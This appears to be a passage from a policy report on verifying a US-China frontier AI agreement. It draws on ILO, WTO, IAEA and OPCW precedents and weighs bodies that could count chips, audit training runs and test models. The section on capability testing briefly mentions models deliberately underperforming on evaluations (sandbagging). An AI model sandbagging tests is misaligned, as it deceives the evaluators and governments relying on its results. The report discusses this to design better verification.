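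The US considered the ILO's findings but made its own decision. Inspectors did not recommend a percentage, and US officials could also listen to unions, companies and their own embassy. This suited the ILO, which could report a bad factory without formally deciding whether thousands of people elsewhere would lose work.

The inspectors first published a summary of their findings, then published results for each factory after it had been given a chance to improve. Their eighth report, in April 2004, followed up on 62 of 65 factories from an earlier round. A Maquila Solidarity Network summary of the ILO's findings lists frequent errors in pay, forced or excessive overtime in a substantial number of factories, and discrimination against union members in some, but no cases of forced or child labour. Conditions had improved in many places, but factories could evidently still break the law in many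 ways under "substantial compliance".

### What happened when the quotas ended

The reward disappeared on 1 January 2005, when the worldwide system of clothing quotas expired. The law article *The ILO's Better Factories Cambodia program* describes how Cambodia kept the monitoring, which became part of a new programme called Better Factories Cambodia. The Carnegie Endowment (2006) reported that exports and jobs had continued to grow, and explained that foreign buyers valued the monitoring as "reputation insurance".

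This evidence is encouraging but not conclusive. The Carnegie report summarises work by Polaski, who was the US State Department's labour envoy during the agreement and so was not a neutral judge. Some of Cambodia's growth may also have come from buyers who could not get enough clothing from China, because the United States and the EU put new limits on Chinese clothing for several years after 2005.

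The programme also stopped naming individual factories in 2006 and resumed in 2014. Economists who studied the inspection records found that factories mostly kept their earlier gains but improved more slowly without publicity. Buyers can replace a government's reward only if they know which factories to avoid.

Factory inspectors could do little about the state's conduct. In January 2014, for example, Cambodian security forces killed at least four people during protests by garment workers over pay. A monitor with access only to companies would have the same limitation under an AI agreement, because a government might run the most sensitive projects itself.

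Cambodia is only a partial model for the United States and China. It was a small exporter that badly wanted access to a large market, and the US government judged its conduct and granted the reward. China would be unlikely to accept that arrangement for AI, even in exchange for access to advanced US chips. A reward would be more acceptable if each side had something to gain and neither could withhold it alone.

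### A review body that exporters hardly use

An outside body named in a trade agreement may get little work. Some developing countries pay private companies to check the price, quantity and quality of goods before export, a practice that covered about 2% of world trade in the mid-1990s (Rome, 2015, in *The Background Requirements and Future of the GATT WTO Preshipment Inspection Agreement*). A WTO agreement created an Independent Entity to review exporters' complaints about these companies. According to an archived WTO page, the Entity works with two private associations, the International Federation of Inspection Agencies for the inspectors and the International Chamber of Commerce for the exporters. Exporters have hardly used it since it opened in 1996. One likely reason is that they must first complain to the inspection company, a step that the International Trade Administration, a US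 agency, also advises. Most disputes are probably too small to take further, and many countries have since stopped using this kind of inspection. An inexpensive review body may still be worth having, since companies may behave better if someone can review their decisions. But drafters should estimate how many cases an outside body would receive before they build a procedure around it. They should also provide for a successor, since bodies can change, as the inspectors' federation did when it merged into another association in 2018.

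### Should an outside finding bind, create a presumption or only inform?

Binding findings work best for a narrow question that the body can answer by an agreed method. The number of FLOP used in a declared training run could be such a question. Whether the model is dangerous could not, because two competent evaluators might reasonably disagree. Even the FLOP count would involve some judgement, as the IMF's work on reserves did, so the parties should settle the method first and allow a short period for correcting errors:

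> If [the body] measures a training run's computation under Annex C within 21 days of a request, the Commission and any tribunal under this Agreement shall accept the measurement unless a Party shows within 10 days that [the body] misapplied Annex C.

This wording expressly covers the tribunal, which Article XV of GATT does not, and leaves the legal consequences to the commission and the tribunal. The parties should hesitate to make a body's findings binding if one of them has much more influence in that body. For example, the United States has by far the largest share of votes in the IMF, and China would notice a similar imbalance in an AI body.

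A presumption is better when there are several acceptable ways to reach the same goal. Developers could follow a recognised procedure for testing models before release, or use their own if they could defend it:

> A Party whose developers follow [the standard] is presumed to comply with Article 4. The other Party may rebut the presumption with evidence of a serious risk that [the standard] does not address. Departure from [the standard] is not in itself a breach.

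The last sentence settles the question of the burden of proof in advance, which took two rounds to resolve in the hormone case. Allowing evidence of a new risk matters more in AI than in food safety, because a model may gain an ability that nobody considered when the standard was written.

Where the decision is mainly political, such as whether to lift a penalty or grant a reward, the outside body should only inform it. The danger is that governments will ignore an inconvenient report. Publication helps, as it did in Cambodia, but some findings about AI will be too sensitive to publish. The parties can at least require an answer:

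> Before deciding, the Commission shall consider [the body]'s report. If the Commission departs from a finding in the report, it shall give both Parties and [the body] written reasons within 14 days.

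## Paying for the work, protecting secrets and planning for failure

Clauses like these are useful only while the outside body keeps working. Even a willing body may have to stop because its members have not paid their dues or a government has ordered its inspectors out. The parties can make this less likely by agreeing in advance who pays, what inspectors may see and who is liable for mistakes. They also need a plan in case the work stops anyway.

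### Paying the body

Monitoring the 2015 Iran deal was fairly cheap. The IAEA put the extra cost at €9.2 million a year, of which €3.0 million was for applying the additional protocol and €6.2 million was for checks that only the deal required. It expected the deal's own checks to continue for fifteen years, over which time both would have cost about €138 million in total.

The agency still had no room for the Iran work in its regular budget, which members fund through compulsory dues. In the IAEA's *Modifications to The Agency's Programme and Budget 2016–2017* (2015), the director general entered the work as "unfunded" and left the 2016 regular budget unchanged. Voluntary contributions had to cover the full cost until the end of 2016, and the regular budget later covered part of it.

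Voluntary money can both arrive and run out quickly. When the governments concluded the deal in July 2015, the agency expected the contributions funding its monitoring of the earlier interim deal to last only until the end of September. The board's approval depended on money being available, so the agency could have stopped work if donors had not kept contributing.

Voluntary funding can also dilute an agency's neutrality and give donors too much say over its priorities, as John Carlson and John Tilemann warn in The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*. In an AI agreement, China would have good reason to distrust an inspectorate funded mainly by American donations, as would the United States if the donations were Chinese.

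A regular budget spreads the cost over many countries, but only if they pay. By May 2026 the IAEA's members owed it €124.2 million, nearly a third of the dues for 2025, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026). In June the director general told the board that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. The European Union complained in *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) that more than half the members had not paid, including some of the largest contributors. The director general had given a similar warning in 2023, when 44% of members were in arrears (World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*).

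The United States and China are together responsible for 45% of the IAEA's budget, and Carlson and Tilemann write that both have increasingly paid late. The only penalty is that a member more than two years in arrears loses its vote. An AI agreement that relied on the IAEA's regular budget would therefore depend on dues from these two governments, and each would be under less pressure to pay on time than if it had promised the money directly to the other.

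Fees from the parties are the best way to fund the body's work under an agreement between two rich states, provided that the parties pay in advance, as the United States and Canada did with their $10 million fund for lumber cases. Each government could deposit half of the next year's costs before that year begins. The body could also hold a reserve of six months' spending, because the US Congress approves most funding one year at a time and is often late. If one government missed a payment, the other could cover it temporarily and claim the money back.

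The body should also be allowed to keep unspent funds. The United Nations says its current rules require the secretariat to credit unspent funds to member states, even when it underspent because their dues never arrived. The UN was short of cash in 2026, when US arrears stood at $2.04 billion and China's at $429 million.

### The interim appeal arrangement at the WTO

Members of a body who haven't joined an agreement may object to paying for it. When the WTO's appeals body could no longer hear cases, a government that lost a dispute could avoid a final ruling by appealing. The European Union, China and 17 other members responded in April 2020 with the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). They agreed to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators under Article 25 of the WTO's dispute rules, which allows arbitration.

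The participants asked the WTO's Director-General to make sure the arbitrators had legal and administrative support. The European Commission's *Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement Pursuant to Article 25 of the DSU* (2020) called for a support structure "entirely separate from the WTO Secretariat staff" and from the divisions that help panels. The participants wanted the support staff to be independent of the officials who had worked on the ruling under appeal, but the wording sounded like a request for a new department.

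The United States, which had not joined, objected on 5 June 2020. In a letter to the Director-General, its ambassador, Dennis Shea, accepted that members could use Article 25 but opposed both creating a new division and using the WTO's budget (Kanth, *US rejects EU-led interim appeal arbitration arrangement*, 2020). He wrote that members who wanted separate staff should pay for them, and that a permanent structure made no sense for "perhaps two or three disputes over the next few years". China's commerce ministry replied that the arrangement complied with WTO rules (Global Times, *Efforts to derail MPIA inconsistent with WTO principles*, 2020).

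The US objection mattered because a single member can hold up the WTO's budget. IELP Blog's *Who's Going To Pay For Supporting The MPIA?* (2020) concluded that a special division would not be possible. The United States had already used budget talks in late 2019 to press for less money for the appeals body and lower pay for arbitrators. Stewart's *WTO Dispute Settlement* (2020) recorded that the WTO had moved 23 of the appeals body's staff to other divisions by March 2020.

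The participants never got their separate division, but Trade Law Daily (2023) reported that the WTO lent staff for the first appeal from divisions that do not normally work on disputes. The WTO also pays MPIA arbitrators from its regular budget for disputes. The US letter therefore seems to have blocked the new division but not the use of WTO resources. A drafter who needs an organisation's shared resources will usually do better to ask for existing staff under an existing budget line than for a new office.

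The MPIA has worked well the few times members have used it. Its first award, in December 2022, came 74 days after Colombia appealed a ruling against its duties on European frozen fries. The appeals body had averaged 360 days over its last 20 cases. Compliance was much slower. A panel rejected Colombia's first attempt to comply in October 2025, and Colombia revoked the duties only in March 2026, according to the European Commission (2026). The second award, in 2025, concerned China's enforcement of patent rights.

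Two appeals in six years is about what Shea predicted. The WTO's Director-General argues that the number of appeals is the wrong measure, because participants have also promised one another not to appeal to the empty Appellate Body (EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*). The growth in membership supports her. Cambodia became the 62nd participant in September 2026, and the group now accounts for 60.4% of world trade (The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*). The United States remains outside and has blocked the selection of new appeals judges 100 times (Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*).

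### Protecting secrets

Inspectors in an AI data centre could learn how a developer trains its models or where its security is weak. In the worst case, they could obtain the model weights. Nuclear and chemical inspectorates have faced similar problems for decades, and their main protection is to collect less information. The IAEA's model safeguards agreement limits the agency to the minimum information it needs. If a state considers a plant's design especially sensitive, inspectors can study the drawings on the state's premises without taking copies.

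During the most intrusive inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host can use "managed access". It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to a sample of buildings that they choose. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern by other means. Drafters should not copy this list unchanged into an AI agreement, because logging off computers could hide the training run that the inspectors came to check. A better rule would let inspectors run software that both governments have examined and take away only the result.

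National law may add limits. When the US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it required that no sample collected in the United States be sent to a foreign laboratory. Congress would probably demand limits at least as strict for model weights.

States can also refuse individual inspectors. The IAEA sends a government each candidate's name, nationality and qualifications, and under the basic safeguards agreement the government has 30 days to accept or refuse. For states with an additional protocol, three months' silence counts as acceptance. At the OPCW, silence counts as acceptance after 30 days. A government cannot remove an inspector from a visit that the OPCW has already announced.

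The right to refuse inspectors is easy to abuse. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors, about a third of the IAEA's core group for the country. The agency's director general protested, but Iran's safeguards agreement allowed it to refuse them. An AI agreement could limit each government to refusing, say, a fifth of the list each year, and treat silence after 30 days as consent. The body should also check inspectors' past employers, shareholdings and security risks itself, because a government will look mainly for the other side's spies.

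The OPCW's director general must investigate any leak. The director general can discipline the employee responsible and, in a serious case, waive their immunity so that a national court can try them. The convention exempts the organisation from liability for leaks by its staff. That exemption may be tolerable when the secret is a chemical process, but no payment would recover a stolen copy of a model's weights.

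A leak can also end an inspectorate. The UN commission that searched for Iraq's banned weapons in the 1990s relied heavily on staff lent by governments. In January 1999 US newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The inspectors had left the month before, ahead of US and British air strikes, and the commission never went back. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced it with a body whose staff worked for the UN, but inspections did not resume until November 2002. An AI inspectorate should employ its experts itself while they have access to sites, even though the shortage of people with the skills makes borrowing them tempting.

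### Who answers for a wrongful act or a mistake

An international organisation is responsible for its own breaches of international law. The usual starting point is the draft articles that the International Law Commission completed in 2011, though they are not a treaty and some reflect little practice. Under the articles, an organisation is responsible for what its staff do in an official capacity, even if they exceed their instructions. Its members are not responsible just because they belong to it.

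Responsibility for an act by borrowed staff depends on who had effective control of that act. In 2013 the Dutch Supreme Court used this test to hold the Netherlands responsible for the deaths of three men at Srebrenica in 1995. Dutch peacekeepers serving under the UN had made the men leave the peacekeepers' compound. If a US laboratory lent an engineer to an AI inspectorate and still gave that person orders, the United States might be responsible for what the engineer did.

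The articles cover only breaches of an obligation, and a damaging error may not be a breach. Suppose an inspectorate carefully follows the agreed method but overestimates the size of a training run because of a faulty meter, and the other government imposes a penalty. The inspectorate has probably done nothing unlawful. The agreement should therefore require the inspectorate to correct errors promptly, and it should specify whether the other government must then lift the penalty and repay what it collected.

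An organisation's immunity may stop courts from hearing victims' claims, even when the organisation has broken the law. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and the outbreak killed nearly 10,000 people. US courts dismissed the victims' claims because of the UN's immunity. The UN apologised in 2016 but never accepted legal liability.

Some organisations have less immunity from lawsuits than the UN. In 2015 Indian farmers and fishermen filed a suit in Washington against the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's arm for lending to companies. They said a coal plant it had financed was damaging their land, water and catch. In *Jam v. IFC* (2019), the US Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to one that a 1945 law gives international organisations only the immunity that foreign governments have today, which does not cover many commercial activities. The plaintiffs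 still lost, because the lower courts found their case was essentially about conduct in India.

Inspecting a data centre under a treaty is unlikely to count as commercial activity, but renting equipment or selling testing services might. The Supreme Court noted in *Jam* that an organisation's founding treaty can give it wider immunity. Negotiators should check whether the founding treaty of their chosen body does so, and grant any missing protection in the separate agreement. In exchange, that agreement's arbitration clause should also cover claims by companies whose property the body damages, because immunity would otherwise leave them with nobody to sue.

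Private bodies usually have no immunity, although English law protects an institution such as the LCIA from liability for its appointments unless it acts in bad faith. A small testing company could not risk a lawsuit from a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so it would want an indemnity, meaning a promise by the governments to pay its legal costs and any damages. The indemnity should exclude deliberate wrongdoing. It also needs a cap, because US agencies generally cannot promise unlimited payments without authority from Congress.

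### The inspectors in South Korea, 1953 to 1956

The armistice that halted the Korean War in July 1953 barred both sides from bringing in reinforcements or additional weapons. A commission of four countries that had not fought in the war and were not parties to the armistice was to check this. The US-led UN Command chose Sweden and Switzerland, and the North Koreans and Chinese chose Poland and Czechoslovakia. The commission had twenty small teams, ten of them for fixed posts at ports of entry, five on each side.

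Inspections in the north failed almost immediately. *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson, 2006) reports that the teams had to announce their checks two hours ahead and could not see original documents, and that their findings always matched the North Korean reports exactly. The commission could not overcome this because it had an even number of members and no way to break a tie. In October 1953, the UN Command asked it to look for smuggled fighter jets, but the Polish and Czechoslovak members delayed the visit, and the commission could not agree on a report afterwards.

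The UN Command also hindered inspections. Jonsson notes that inspectors in the south faced similar restrictions from April 1954. US officials suspected the Polish and Czechoslovak delegations of spying. Around New Year 1955, the South Korean police chief said he could not guarantee their safety. By then Sweden had warned the UN that it might leave the commission.

On 31 May 1956 the UN Command announced that it would provisionally suspend the inspections in its territory "during the time that your side continues in default" (note to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Korea*, 1956). North Korea and China offered to let the teams leave if the commission could send them back when needed, but the UN Command refused. Britain, France and the Netherlands, all on the American side in the war, asked for a delay, which Washington also refused. On 9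 June the UN Command moved the last 16 inspectors to Panmunjom, on the armistice line (U.S. State Department's *Circular Telegram From the Department of State to Certain Diplomatic Missions*), after giving the commission's secretariat four hours' notice.

Jonsson considers the suspension a breach of the armistice, which allowed changes only if both sides agreed. The State Department told its allies that the north's violations gave it a legal right to act. That argument was reasonable, because treaty law generally lets one side suspend a treaty after a serious breach by the other, but the restrictions in the south weakened it. No tribunal could settle the dispute. In June 1957 the UN Command also suspended the ban on new weapons, which had outlasted the inspections by only a year.

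### The US withdrawals of 2026

A government can also leave the organisation that does the work. On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies, 31 of them in the UN system, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). The 66 include the UN climate convention and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026)). They also include IUCN, which hosts the secretariat of the wetlands convention.

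IBFD's *United States Orders Withdrawal from 66 International Entities* (2026) explains that, for UN bodies, the US withdrawal order meant ending participation or funding. A government can do either well before it legally leaves. Leaving the climate convention, for example, takes a year from formal notice, but a government can stop attending meetings the next day.

Although the United States remains in the IAEA, an AI agreement should provide that a party that leaves the inspecting body must still admit the body's inspectors and pay its share of the costs. When North Korea left the IAEA in 1994, the agency maintained that its safeguards agreement with the country was still binding because it did not depend on membership.

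### Early signs of trouble

Most of these failures took months or years to develop, which would have given the parties time to prepare.

| How the work stops | Early sign | What the parties can do then |
|---|---|---|
| The body refuses the task | Its lawyers keep asking for clarification, or the task never reaches the board's agenda | Ask the substitute body to confirm that it is still willing |
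| One member blocks its board | That member holds up routine decisions, as the United States did in 2016 when it opposed the reappointment of a WTO appeals judge | Seek approval for staff and money several years ahead |
| Its funding dries up | The largest contributors pay late, and the body cancels travel or leaves posts empty | Pay the next instalment early and draw on the reserve |
| The host expels its staff | Longer notice for visits, fewer documents, refused visas or warnings about safety | Protest in writing each time and prepare temporary checks |
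| An important member withdraws | The government reviews its memberships, as the United States did from February 2025, or leaves its seat empty | Obtain written confirmation that access and payments will continue |

The body will often notice these signs before the parties do. The separate agreement should require it to report any refusal of access within a day and to warn the parties when it has less than six months of funding left. The agreement should also require it to give six months' notice before leaving and to hand over its records.

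### A fallback in stages

A fallback needs a trigger that nobody can dispute, and the MPIA has a good one. Participants may use the MPIA only if the WTO's appeals body has fewer than three members on the day a panel issues its final report to the parties. A government may leave the MPIA, but any arbitration agreement it has already made for a particular dispute remains in force. The following clause adapts both ideas for an inspectorate.

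> 1. If [the body] has not begun the tasks in Annex A within 180 days after this Agreement enters into force, or later stops performing any of them for 30 days in a row, either Party may give the other a notice of failure.
> 2. If [the body] is not performing all the tasks 45 days after the notice, each Party shall within seven days offer them to [the substitute body], and shall admit and pay it on the same terms.
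> 3. From the tenth day after the notice until [the body] or [the substitute body] is performing all the tasks, each Party shall admit the other's inspectors for the temporary checks in Annex B.
> 4. If a Party refuses a temporary check for 14 days, the other may, on seven days' notice, suspend its obligations listed in Annex C until the check takes place.
> 5. Notice of failure, suspension or withdrawal does not end any duty to protect secrets, preserve records, pay sums already due or complete a dispute already begun.

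The temporary checks begin before the substitute takes over because evidence of a training run is easy to delete. They have to be modest, since each government would be admitting the other's officials. Annex B might let those officials count chips, read electricity meters and check seals, but not access the models. The substitute should agree in writing to serve before the agreement takes effect, or it may also refuse when asked under paragraph 2.

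Paragraph 4 makes suspension depend on a refused check, not on the inspectorate's failure. Otherwise a government that wanted to escape the limits could cut off the inspectorate's funding, wait for it to close and then declare itself free of them. Annex C should list the limits on training but leave out the duty to warn of dangerous incidents, which both sides would need even more if inspections stopped.

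With a clause like this in Korea, the UN Command could have asked for a temporary check in the north in 1953 and, if refused, suspended its own limits three weeks later without an argument with its allies. North Korea and China could have used the same clause against the restrictions in the south. The clause might well have ended the limits on weapons earlier than 1957, because it lets a government lawfully suspend its limits when the other side will not accept any checks.

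## Matching frontier AI tasks to existing bodies

The fallback clause leaves the inspectorate's name blank, and there is no obvious choice for frontier AI. Verification includes counting chips and data centres, checking what a training run did, testing models for dangerous capabilities, investigating incidents and setting the thresholds. These jobs need different access and skills, and a drafter can give them to different bodies or leave some with the parties.

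*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates the work developers declare from the work they hide. For declared work, a verifier has to confirm that a model came from the training run the developer describes and that it has the properties the rules require. For undeclared work, the verifier has to account for everything that known data centres do and search for unreported ones. A body could be good at checking declared work and still be unable to detect undeclared work.

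### Counting chips and finding data centres

To count chips, an inspector has to enter the data halls, check serial numbers against a list and fit seals or cameras so that nobody can move the chips unnoticed. This takes training but no research skill. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concluded that such inspections could begin immediately if governments granted access. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates them as deployable now, although they are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Some checks can be done by video. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes walkthroughs in which a remote auditor tells staff where to point the camera, and rates the method as relatively established.

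Undeclared chips are much harder to find. Epoch AI, a research group, searched permits, company documents and satellite images for the largest AI data centres. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), Epoch AI located the facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but at least hundreds of thousands have no known owner. Governments could find more through intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

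Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100-type chips, but may miss smaller ones. Under the assumptions used earlier for a 100,000-chip data centre, 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to reach 10^26 FLOP but only three days to reach 10^24. Satellites would therefore be useful for checking a high limit on computation but poor for checking a low one.

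New chips are easier to track because TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print them, and three companies supply the fast memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this tracking to keep working even if the limits become much stricter. They identify hidden older chips as the weak point, and found that the eight proposals they compared focus more on controlling chips that inspectors already know about.

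### Checking what a training run did

Compute accounting is one way for inspectors to find out what a site's chips are computing, which they can't learn by counting the chips. It resembles an audit of working hours. The developer logs everything its chips do. Inspectors choose parts of the log, rerun that work on computers both sides trust, and compare the results. They then subtract the confirmed hours from the total. The site passes if the remaining hours are too few for a forbidden run.

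The limit also determines how thorough this audit must be. A stricter limit may be safer in theory, but it leaves far less room for gaps in the log. On the same assumptions about chips, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. A site with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year, so inspectors could rule out a hidden run of that size by confirming how just over 92% of them were used. To rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP, they would have to confirm more than 99.9%.

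The audit needs the developer's code, data and weights, which the developer most wants to keep secret. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) propose running the checks in a neutral data centre that both governments inspect and guard, preferably in a third country. While training a model, the developer would hand over cryptographic commitments, short codes that tie the developer to a piece of data without revealing it. It would later bring the data to the centre, where the codes would prove that nobody had altered it. Software that both sides had examined would check the data and release only the result. Construction could plausibly start now, but some security problems have no publicly known solution that is robust enough.

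Harack and colleagues conclude that governments could not verify compliance with rules on data centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. New security features inside chips would take several years to reach enough data centres, but separate devices that monitor the network might take only months to build and install. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, and expect states to be able to get around both kinds of hardware until research progresses substantially. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to monitor the link between a whole cluster and the outside world, so that inspectors need not attach a device to every chip.

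If an agreement also restricted training methods, inspectors would have to read the code and examine the data. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes both, but notes that methods for proving which data went into a model need more research before anyone can use them.

Inspectors could also interview staff and protect whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues rate these as the most readily available methods, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. In both the United States and China, an engineer who reported a secret project to a foreign inspectorate could be prosecuted. An agreement that relied on whistleblowers would have to require both governments to change their secrecy laws.

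### Testing models for dangerous capabilities

Testers check, for instance, whether a model can help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. They need computing power, specialists in each danger and extended access to the model, preferably with its safeguards off. The work is routine in some respects. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the US centre agreed in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the centre's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing in updated form.

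Evaluation results are harder to use in a treaty. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, point out that small changes to a prompt can alter a score considerably, and that no one can anticipate every way a model might cause harm. They quote Britain's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. They also describe researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because it may answer biology questions well and still be little help to a novice trying to make a weapon.

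Even a failed test is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. Some models can deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, and a government could submit a weaker model than the one it uses. A verifier would therefore have to confirm that the tested and deployed models are the same. Scher and Thiergart suggest running both models in a secure part of the chip that accepts only code approved by both sides, but warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

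An outside body could report what a model did in agreed tests, but an agreement should not ask it to declare the model safe, because it could not responsibly do so.

### Investigating incidents and setting thresholds

To investigate an incident, experts need the developer's logs, a copy of the model as it was at the time, and access to the people who were running it. They may also need the victim's records, which could be in another country. Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not currently verify an agreement on detecting and responding to AI emergencies, and rate verification only a "maybe" after five years of work. They also note that governments have often failed to report major outbreaks consistently under the World Health Organization's rules, so a duty to report AI hazards may not be enough.

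The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, proposes a more modest arrangement in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. Technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists would take part in consultation and review after an incident. Civil aviation is a possible model. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft can send representatives. Similarly, if a US model caused damage in China, China would lead the inquiry and American experts would take part, without either government needing a standing international inspectorate.

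Setting thresholds requires no access to a data centre, but someone has to judge how capable a model trained with a given amount of computation will be. Scholefield and colleagues list proposed treaty thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. The thresholds would also need frequent revision, since better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less computation. One proposal they cite would allow a revision every couple of months.

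A technical body can recommend a number, but choosing it is a political decision because it determines which companies may continue their work and how much risk everyone else must accept. Neither the United States nor China is likely to leave that decision to outsiders.

### Which nuclear methods carry over

Many proposals for an AI inspectorate take the IAEA as their model. The usual objection is that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is a general-purpose technology that is developed by private companies and hard to detect. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and found that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, for example by showing that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

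*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 IAEA tools with possible AI versions and discusses three in detail. Krawec rates a database of public information as highly feasible, voluntary reporting by developers as moderately feasible, and compulsory hardware inventories as having low feasibility, because no central body exists to demand them. The table adds some of the agency's other methods.

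| IAEA method | AI version | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Searching public sources | A database of permits, shipping records, company announcements and research papers | Yes, and it needs no government's consent |
| Voluntary reports | Developers publish more about training, testing and incidents | Partly, because companies can stop or leave things out |
| Lists of nuclear items | Lists of chips and other hardware in each data centre | Yes, but someone must have the power to demand and check them |
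| Seals and cameras | Seals on racks and cameras in halls | Yes for hardware, but they cannot stop someone copying a file |
| Weighing and measuring material | None | No, because computation is not a substance and nobody can weigh it afterwards |
| Wiping surfaces for traces of uranium | None | No, because training leaves no comparable physical trace |

The IAEA compares what a state declares with inspectors' findings and outside information. Its database of public sources collects new items twice a day, and analysts check them by hand, usually for no more than an hour daily. An independent research group could build a similar database for AI without anyone's permission, as Krawec recommends. It could show inspectors where to look, but it could not prove that a country was complying.

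The IAEA's methods suit chips better than AI models because chips are physical objects with serial numbers, like the fuel assemblies that inspectors already count at reactors. But a chip looks the same whether it has been used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions, whereas an inspector can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is.

Nuclear safeguards also rely on more stable quantities than a FLOP threshold would. For planning purposes, the IAEA assumes that a state needs about 8 kilograms of plutonium for a first bomb. That figure has a basis in physics, whereas the compute needed for a given AI capability can fall as software improves. The agency aims to detect the diversion of the most sensitive unused material within about a month, but a large training run could be over by then.

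Nuclear history also shows that a plan for international control can fail for political reasons. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international organisation take control of dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal, according to one study that Hatz reviews, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. China could make the same complaint about an AI agency that froze capabilities while US companies were ahead.

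### The candidates

No existing body combines legal power, technical skill and the trust of both governments. The IAEA comes closest on inspection because it knows how to send people into guarded sites and keep a chain of evidence. But its work is among the furthest from AI, it has few AI specialists, and its statute and budget limit what it can do. Its former inspectors could train AI inspectors sooner than the agency could start inspecting AI.

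The institutes that understand frontier models belong to governments. The US centre is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for most of 2026, but NIST now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its agreements with developers are voluntary. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that President Trump's June 2026 order encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access before a release, down from 90 in earlier drafts.

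CAISI is also small. *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research* (Almeida, 2026) puts its fiscal 2026 funding at $10 million, a third less than Lee and Hedlin's figure. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office concerns reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its test findings. If those reports are right, a US official could withhold results that China was counting on.

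The UK institute has a strong record of testing models, but it would not reassure Beijing because it belongs to a US ally. China's nearest counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, has the opposite problem. It began work in February 2025 and links universities, laboratories and research institutes, several of them close to the state. It mainly represents Chinese researchers abroad and has no known power to inspect developers.

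These institutes work together in a network that governments founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025, members meeting in San Diego renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports that Britain became its coordinator. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members, not including China: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

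In 2026 the network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, on subjects such as choosing tests and drawing out a model's full abilities. The guidance is useful technical work, but it gives the network no authority over any developer. NIST (2026) also said that the US centre will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, so Beijing has little reason to see it as neutral.

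The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, runs the reporting scheme for the AI code of conduct that the G7 adopted in 2023. Companies answer questions about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers without auditing them. The OECD's members include the United States but not China.

The standards organisations ISO and IEC jointly publish AI standards and have members from both countries. Both countries also belong to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. None of the three organisations inspects AI developers, although a treaty can give legal weight to a standard. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and assess only civilian uses. The United States voted against appointing them in February 2026.

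| Body | Legal power | Skill and staff | Washington and Beijing | Record | Suitable work now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Statute covers atomic energy | Experienced inspectors, few AI specialists | Both are members | Decades of inspections | Advice on seals, evidence and training |
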